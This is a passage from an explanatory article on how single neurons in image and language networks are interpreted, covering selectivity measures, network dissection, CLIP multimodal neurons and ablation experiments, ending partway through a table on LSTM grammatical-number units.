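# Individual neurons in deep networks and their effect on behaviour

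## What a neuron is and what can be asked of it

An artificial neural network consists of small computing units called neurons, or units, arranged in layers that feed into one another. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. This number, called the neuron's activation, changes from input to input. A neuron in a network that sorts photographs might output 0 for a beach and 7.5 for a dog, and people would then say that it "fires" on dogs.

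Engineers design a training process that adjusts a network's weights (the strengths of its connections) until the network does its task well, but they do not assign jobs to individual neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases they don't. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms, and the field began with single neurons. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 442,368 neurons (12,288 in each of 36 layers), according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effect of artificially changing each one's activation. Researchers still disagree about whether the single neuron is the right thing to study, partly because they expect different things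 of it.

### Neurons in image networks

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a neuron is a filter, which is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture or the output of an earlier layer. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron therefore has one activation per position, and together these form a map of where in the image it responded and how strongly. To measure its response to the whole image, a researcher has to reduce the map to a single number, usually its highest or average value.

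Much of the early work used InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Activation atlas*, an article about that network, describes activations as numbers that measure how much each neuron fired.

### Neurons in language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, usually several thousand numbers long. Hugging Face's *J-Space* follows this vector through the model. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Attention blocks then move information between positions, and each attention or MLP block adds an update. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a matrix called the unembedding turn the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and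 a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the running sum as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of that layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block.

The neurons sit inside the MLP blocks. Each has an input side, which reads the residual stream, and an output vector, which it writes back. In older designs the input side is one weight vector and the activation rarely falls much below zero. Many newer models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020; *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. A SwiGLU neuron has two weight vectors on its input side. Gerstner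 and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, give the formula for one of them. With $x$ for the (normalised) residual stream, the activation is

$$h = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the neuron adds $h\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing, which gives a large positive number when $x$ points the same way as the weights. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. It does dip slightly below zero in between, to about −0.28 at the lowest. So the gate reading mostly sets whether the neuron acts at all, and the other reading sets how much and with which sign.

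$w_{\text{out}}$ is fixed after training, so the neuron writes the same vector on every input, scaled by a multiplier that changes with the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector (a direction added to push a model's output) that the context switches on.

### A worked example

In a toy model, the residual stream holds only two numbers. The first is positive when a weather word is likely to come next. The second is positive when the text so far is gloomy and negative when it is cheerful. A neuron in the last layer has $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{in}} = (0, 1)$ and $w_{\text{out}} = (0, 0.25)$. The unembedding vectors are $(1, 2)$ for "rain" and $(1, -2)$ for "sun".

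Suppose $x = (2, 3)$ on a gloomy sentence that is about to mention the weather. The gate reading is 2, and Swish(2) is about 1.76. The other reading is 3, so the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.28. The neuron adds 5.28 × (0, 0.25) = (0, 1.32) to the residual stream. Ignoring the final normalisation, this raises the logit of "rain" by 1.32 × 2 = 2.64 and lowers the logit of "sun" by the same amount. The rise multiplies the odds of "rain" by $e^{2.64}$, or about 14, against any token whose logit is unchanged.

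The same arithmetic covers the other combinations of signs:

| Text | Gate reading | Other reading | Activation | Change in "rain" | Change in "sun" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy, weather word due | 2 | 3 | +5.28 | +2.64 | −2.64 |
| Cheerful, weather word due | 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −2.64 | +2.64 |
| Gloomy, no weather word due | −2 | 3 | −0.72 | −0.36 | +0.36 |
| Cheerful, no weather word due | −2 | −3 | +0.72 | +0.36 | −0.36 |

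A strong negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector, which here promotes "sun". Researchers call each sign of a neuron's activation a pole and often study the two separately. In the 2026 dispute, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) counts poles rather than whole neurons when estimating how many have one main function, and the reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), defines the term in the same way.

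When its gate is open, the weather neuron writes more of whatever its second weight vector detects. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) call this conditional enrichment. A depletion neuron does the opposite: it detects a direction and removes it. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that enrichment dominates in the early and middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion.

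Real neurons are less tidy than the toy example. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector lies close to the unembedding of "again". They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. In 67.7% of cases the gate reading was positive and the other reading negative, so the neuron was subtracting "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17.34% both readings were negative, which multiply to give a positive activation. The strongest of these activations occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". The activation was also positive when both readings were positive, but the researchers saw no obvious pattern in those cases. Positive activations of a single neuron can therefore include two different kinds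 of case, and a list of this neuron's highest activations would have missed the interpretable kind.

### Four questions about one neuron

People who say that a neuron "is for" something may be making any of four claims: that it responds to the thing, that some behaviour depends on it, that it can produce the behaviour by itself, or that it means the thing. Each claim needs different evidence, and the weather neuron shows that some of them can be true when others are false.

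To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text and collects the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Suppose that for the weather neuron these are mostly shipping forecasts, which are full of weather words. The researcher would then know what kind of text activates the neuron most strongly, but not how the neuron affects the model's output.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs the neuron by replacing its activation with an uninformative value such as zero. Suppose that on a gloomy sentence the logits are 11 for "rain" and 3 for "sun". With the neuron set to zero they become 8.36 and 5.64, and the model still answers "rain", so the answer did not depend on the neuron even though it fired strongly. Whether the answer depends on the neuron varies with what the rest of the network contributes on that input. If the original logits were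 7 for "rain" and 3 for "sun", the same ablation would give 4.36 and 5.64, and the model would answer "sun".

The reverse experiment tests whether the neuron is enough to produce the behaviour by setting its activation high where it would otherwise be low. In a cheerful sentence where "sun" scores 6 and "rain" scores 4, moving the activation from −5.28 to +5.28 changes the scores to 0.72 and 9.28, so the model now predicts "rain". After "two plus two makes", where "four" scores 15 and "rain" scores −1, the same setting raises "rain" by less than 3 points, too little for anyone to notice. The neuron can therefore produce talk of rain only where a weather word is already likely.

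No single measurement settles what a neuron means. A description of a neuron is a hypothesis, and a good one predicts cases that weren't used to write it. "Shipping forecasts" fits the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and "rain rather than sun" fits its effect on the output. "The mood of a sentence about the weather" fits both the positive and negative extremes of its activation. This description also predicts that a forecast of calm seas and blue skies should drive the activation negative, which "shipping forecasts" gets wrong.

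A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, shows the same gap between inputs and output outside toy models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has the same simple effect in two unrelated contexts. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

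### The grandmother cell

The practice of studying neurons one at a time comes from brain research. In his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*, Horace Barlow asked how the firing of single sensory neurons relates to what a person experiences, and answered with five "dogmas". One is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on the organised pattern of these interactions. Another is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow called this a neuron doctrine for psychology in the paper's subtitle.

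By then neuroscientists were already joking about a more extreme idea. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the joke to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s. In it, a surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, however she appears, and removes them all. The patient still remembers the food she cooked but not who cooked it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic units. The rival view, ensemble coding, holds that only the pattern of activity across a group of cells identifies the grandmother. One cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women. Barlow took a position between the two, that a small number of cells represents each percept.

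The story combines the first two questions. The cells the surgeon removes respond only to a mother, and without them the patient cannot think of his mother. Evidence for the first half came in the early 1970s, when Gross and colleagues reported neurons in the monkey's temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces, though even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces. Researchers recording from epilepsy patients later found a neuron that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 others. The next day it also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star, and because experimenters can never test a cell's response to every stimulus, they can't rule out other responses like this.

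The second half of the idea, that such cells have causal effects, has less support. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing*, a paper accepted for publication in 2016, reports finding no case of a person who lost the ability to recognise one highly familiar object and nothing else, and treats this as evidence against such effects. But as Gross notes, many cells might respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two would change nothing, and no natural injury is likely to hit all of them and spare their neighbours. In an artificial network, a researcher can easily silence any exact set of neurons, observe the effect and then restore them.

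Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, count a 2012 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues among the early studies that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts in trained networks. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported finding object detectors in convolutional networks (CNNs) trained to classify scenes. But researchers also kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over an overlapping set of neurons.

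Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. Its researchers and others turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a learned feature, usually a direction that spans many neurons. A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced circuits as something to find by studying the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues build some circuits from neurons and others from learned features, and compare the two kinds.

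## What makes a neuron fire

A neuron is selective when it responds much more strongly to one kind of input than to others. To measure selectivity, researchers run the network on a large set of labelled images or texts, record the neuron's activation on each one, and compare the activations with the labels. There are several ways to score this comparison, and the same neuron can score high on one measure and low on another.

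### Measuring selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience called the class selectivity index. It applies to networks that sort images into classes:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that drives it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation across all other classes. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues note that a neuron with a little information about every class would get a low score.

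Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, and that it fires on 90% of airplane images and 2% of all others. Its index is (0.90 − 0.02) / (0.90 + 0.02), or 0.96. Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show airplanes. The neuron fires on 90 of those and on 198 of the other 9,900, so only 31% of its firings are airplanes. Some measures depend on how common airplanes are and others don't:

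| Measure | 1% of images show airplanes | 50% show airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the share of airplanes it fires on and the share of other images it stays silent on) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Share of firings that are airplanes | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Intersection over union (airplane images it fires on, divided by all images that show an airplane or make it fire) | 0.30 | 0.88 |

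Many researchers look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues collected the top 60 images for each unit in scene classifiers and called the unit an object detector if people gave more than 75% of those images the same label. This method is quick, but it leaves out nearly all of the neuron's activity.

### Network dissection

A neuron in the middle of a scene classifier may respond to snow or wheels, which are not among the network's classes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) therefore compared each neuron with a much longer list of concepts and checked where in the image it fired. They merged several datasets in which people had outlined or labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

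Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the human outlines with a segmentation model, a separate network that labels every pixel. This change let Bau and colleagues test a network on the same kind of images it was trained on, and also test networks that generate images. The 2020 version works as follows:

1. Run the network on images that it did not see in training, and record the unit's map of activations. Enlarge each map to the size of the image.
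2. Find the threshold $t_u$ that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images. The unit counts as firing at those positions. (The 2017 version used 0.5%.)
3. Use the segmentation model to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears.
4. For each concept $c$, compute the intersection over union, or IoU. With $a_u$ for the unit's activation and probabilities taken over all positions in all images, this is

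$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P(c \text{ is present and } a_u > t_u)}{P(c \text{ is present or } a_u > t_u)}$$

5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and discard the match if the IoU is below 4%.

The 4% cut-off is lenient. If a unit fires at 1% of all positions and a concept also covers 1%, their IoU would be about 0.5% if the two were unrelated. An IoU of 4% requires only about 8% of the unit's firing area to lie on the concept. The fixed firing threshold also limits how high a score can go: a unit that fires at 1% of positions cannot score above 10% for a concept that covers 10% of them. Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank. Some of the disagreement between a unit and a concept may also come from errors in the segmentation model, whose own average IoU on objects is 23.4%.

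Bau and colleagues applied the 2020 method to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some of these concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", each matched several units. The number of object parts matched peaked two layers earlier, at 25.

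Unit 150 matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the network's training labels was "airplane". The closest were scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", which don't always contain airplanes. The researchers then tried the unit on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Because this worked on new images with new labels, it is good evidence that the unit carries information about airplanes themselves. It is weaker evidence that the unit is an airplane detector, because airplanes are so rare in ImageNet. If the unit were right 85.6% of the time on both airplanes and other images, only about 1.2% of the ImageNet photographs above the threshold would show airplanes.

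The 2017 study also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. So in this network, training had aligned concepts with individual units far more than chance would.

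Dissection can only give labels from its list. For units that human raters considered interpretable, the raters accepted 71% of dissection's labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" and dissection labelled "crosswalk".

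### Are the detectors really detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that the popular measures make units look far more selective than they are. They recorded the responses of about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classifies correctly. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index, but only 14 had a single class make up more than 90% of the 60 images that activated them most.

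The index often failed to pick out a single class. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans, at 14%. This happens because many units stay at zero for most images, so a few activations can dominate the averages. A unit that fired on one maypole photograph and nothing else would get a perfect score of 1.

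Looking only at a unit's top images can make it seem more selective than it is. Gale and colleagues found a unit with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images, which easily passes the 75% rule. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and another 72 produced an activation of exactly zero. At the lower threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. No unit detected more than 8% of a class without false alarms.

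They found similar problems with units that dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. One of VGG-16's two best bus units, with an IoU of 15%, had buses in 53 of its top 100 images. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest bus IoU had no buses in its top 100.

Defenders of dissection can reply that some of these failures arise because the classes are rare. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the AlexNet collection. If airplanes were that rare, the airplane neuron from the worked example, which fires on 90% of its class and 2% of everything else, would be wrong in 93% of its firings. The 53 buses in the top 100 are about 180 times as many as expected by chance. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, so a response to a bus in the background of a photograph labeled as something else counts as a false alarm.

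They can also point out that networks use these units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that silencing one unit can badly damage recognition of a few classes. Bau and colleagues found that the units most important to VGG-16's recognition of ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Gale and colleagues accept that selective units can matter, but don't think this justifies calling them object detectors.

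How selective a unit must be to deserve the name is partly a question of terminology, as Gale and colleagues say. The evidence supports the claim that many units carry information about the concepts in their labels, but not that the labels fully describe when the units fire. The GoogLeNet unit with no buses among the images that activate it most strongly shows how misleading a label can be. On their project website, Bau and colleagues called the observations of interpretable units "just a hint".

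Neurons can be selective without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in networks with random weights, so a selective unit doesn't prove that the network learned the concept.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the measures used to score how well a concept fits a neuron. They started with a concept that fits well, then made it too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad by adding random labels until there were twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures clearly passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation.

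The share of top images that fit a description never fell when the researchers added labels, so "animal" scores as high as "pet" for a neuron that fires only on cats and dogs. Balanced accuracy, as Bau and colleagues used it for unit 150, often did not fall when the researchers removed labels. In the worked example, too, deleting half of the airplane labels lowers balanced accuracy only from 0.940 to 0.938, but cuts IoU from 0.30 to 0.15. So dissection's measure, IoU, is sound, and the method's weak points are the lenient cut-off and the fixed list of concepts.

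### Photographs, drawings and written names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image network with a text network and learns to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in the image network that fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". A person detector in an older network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 CLIP neurons and judged that 76% were interpretable and another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

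The Spider-Man neuron fires for Spider-Man, but also for real spiders and for other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. This doesn't fit well with the neuron detecting a single character in any medium, or with it detecting any of several separate patterns, such as a mask or a string of letters. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of such neurons as responding to a topic, and more weakly to things associated with it.

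Their study of a Donald Trump neuron supports this. They hand-labelled about 650 images spanning the neuron's range of activation. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron fired more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence, and its activation was negative for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. The neuron is close to a detector for Trump and his symbols at its highest activations, but its lower activations reflect a wider range of associations.

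A neuron can respond to very different things at different activation levels. An East Africa neuron fired most strongly for flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the images that activated it most strongly would have missed these more common responses.

A later layer that read only this neuron's activation could not distinguish the photograph from the word. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, describes a finance neuron that fires for both piggy banks and the string "$$$". As a result, researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by using such text to make the neuron fire. Other neurons can still carry the difference between a photograph and a word, so the whole network doesn't necessarily confuse them.

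"Topic" is also a looser description than "airplane", so it is easier to fit to a neuron after the fact. Some concepts have no known neuron. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one.

### Tools for current models

Dissection suits image networks, where a concept's outline can be compared with a unit's activation map. For language models, researchers usually collect the passages that activate a neuron, have another language model write a description, and test it by using it to predict the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues show that both methods make the same basic comparison between a list of activations and a list of labels. For language models, the labels come from a model's predictions for each token rather than from outlines in an image. The same method works for the learned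 features of sparse autoencoders.

Free-form descriptions are not limited to a fixed list of concepts, but researchers must again choose which inputs to test. Some newer methods for image networks generate pictures from a description and check whether the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that this favours descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on all pets, for example, generated pictures of dogs will reliably activate it, and "dog" will look like a perfect description. For language-model neurons, researchers need to test negative activations as well as positive ones, as with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B.

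## What a network loses when a neuron is removed

A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when a researcher ablates the neuron. A selective neuron may not be necessary. Unit 150 of VGG-16 carries information about airplanes, but later layers might not use that information, or might also get it from other units. Ablating the unit would show how much worse the network performs without it. Necessity in this sense is a matter of degree, and much of the dispute about selective neurons is over how to measure the loss in performance.

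### The argument against selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues tested three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, recorded how much the network's test loss rose, and compared the rise with the unit's class selectivity index. Their argument runs as follows:

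1. If a network depended especially on its class-selective units, removing those units would do more damage than removing others.
2. It does not. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, which means that removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no worse than removing unselective ones.
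3. So class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and people who explain a network through its most selective units may be misled.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to ablation and also made their units less selective. But batch normalisation changes many other things too, so this is weak evidence that selectivity itself does harm.

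A correlation near zero between selectivity and importance means that selective units matter about as much as other units, which could be a lot, so it does not show that selective neurons matter little. The negative correlation in CIFAR-10 came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A snow unit that fires on ski resorts, glaciers and mountain villages would have a fairly low class selectivity index, even if it detected snow reliably.

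### Damage to a single class

The first premise also depends on how researchers measure damage. In a network with 365 equally common classes, if removing a unit made it misclassify every example of one class and affected no others, average accuracy would fall by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately in their 2018 ablation study. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, they found a unit that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. Each class had 200 test images, so the network got 76 fewer images right in those two classes, compared with a net loss of roughly 150 across all 73,000 images. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall"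 by 50 points. For more than half of the units in this layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Searching 365 classes for the worst result will turn up some damage by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation, like the one Bau and colleagues used in 2017, and removed one of the resulting mixtures of units at a time. The worst-hit class usually lost less than when they removed a real unit. The concentrated damage is therefore a property of individual units, not just a result of searching for the worst class.

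The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 40 points and leaves the other 364 classes unchanged, while removing another lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point. Removing the specialised unit lowers average accuracy by 0.11 points and removing the general one lowers it by 1 point, so the general unit looks about nine times as important. Judged by the worst-hit class, the specialised unit looks 40 times as important. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class.

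This reply is weaker for CIFAR-10. With only ten classes, losing one entirely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, a drop that would be hard to miss. Zhou and colleagues tested networks with 365 and 1,000 classes, so their results do not fully explain the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found in the smaller networks.

Selectivity is also only a rough guide to which class a unit's removal will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38% of units in networks not used to train it, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that Morcos co-wrote, reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between selectivity and damage to the worst-hit class. Some highly selective units were critical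 for one class, but many were unimportant.

Removing neurons can cause similar damage to particular classes outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in a general-purpose audio model, removing neurons specific to certain emotions in speech lowered accuracy on anger and happiness but barely changed it on the other emotions. In a test on musical genres, removing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop. Such gains can offset losses in other classes, which is another reason average accuracy can stay almost flat while accuracy on individual classes changes a good deal.

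### The ski-resort experiment

Removing one unit rarely destroys a network's ability to recognize a class. Bau and colleagues studied how many units this ability depends on, using the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on the training images. They then removed sets of units, without retraining the network, and measured accuracy on images held out from training.

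Each class was scored on a balanced two-way test, such as telling ski resorts from all other scenes. Guessing is right 50% of the time on this test, compared with 0.27% when choosing among all 365 classes.

| Units in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important removed | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important removed | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 kept | 77.7% | 2.1% |

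The intact network scores 31.4 points above chance on ski resorts. Removing the four units for snow, mountains, houses and trees lowers the score by 17.4 points. Removing 20 units lowers it by 27.9, and the network can hardly tell ski resorts from other scenes, although its accuracy over all classes falls by less than a point. In the reverse experiment, Bau and colleagues removed the other 492 units and kept only these 20. The network lost 3.7 points on ski resorts but almost all of its ability to classify scenes in general.

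Bau and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the ski-resort experiment for all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. These averages are stronger evidence than the ski-resort figures, which depend on only 100 held-out photographs of ski resorts.

The experiment shows that each class depends on about 4% of the layer's units. It does not by itself show that selective units are the important ones, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage their removal caused, not by what they respond to. They also found that units important to many classes match nameable concepts better than units important to one class or none. This fits the finding of Morcos and colleagues better than it first seems to, because a snow unit can be easy to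 interpret and important to several scenes without being selective for any one of them.

### Training a network to do without selectivity

An ablation starts from a finished network whose training assumed that every neuron would be there. It can show that this network uses a selective neuron, but not whether the network had to learn one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training itself. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

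$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be class-selective for the network to classify inputs, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

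In ResNet18, an 18-layer network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the best setting of a penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. When the penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without it, and below about 0.10 accuracy fell increasingly. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 left accuracy unchanged, and reducing it by a factor of roughly 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and at the strongest setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

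Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had responded to the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. They searched for the mixtures with the highest class selectivity they could find, and the selectivity of these mixtures also fell as the penalty grew. The networks had therefore not simply moved their selectivity into mixtures, except perhaps in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed.

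These results show that an image classifier can do well with much less class selectivity than it would normally learn, but a network trained in the ordinary way may still depend on its selective units and perform worse without them. The penalty also applies only to selectivity for classes, so it might leave snow and bed detectors largely intact.

Later work found that image classifiers do seem to need class-selective neurons early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) strongly penalized class selectivity in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as it learned ImageNet. Networks penalized from the start ended up significantly less accurate. Networks penalized from the end of the first pass through the training images, or from any point in the next few passes, did almost as well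 as those with no penalty. Selectivity in these layers normally rises sharply during the first pass and then falls, so Ranadive and colleagues describe what remains in a finished network as a vestige.

The ablations also show why results from different layers can disagree. In the early and middle layers of the trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, but in the last group of layers it did more damage.

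### Two neurons that keep track of grammatical number

Researchers can run a more precise test with language, because they can write sentences that differ in a single respect. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun, "cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how a language model handles this agreement. Their model was an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers. It reads one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells.

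The model had 1,300 units in two layers. Lakretz and colleagues set each one to zero in turn and checked how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, using 600 sentences of each kind. Only two units stood out, unit 776 for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. In the table, "little change" means a loss of less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Intact model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
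|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
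| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | little change |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | little change | 82% |

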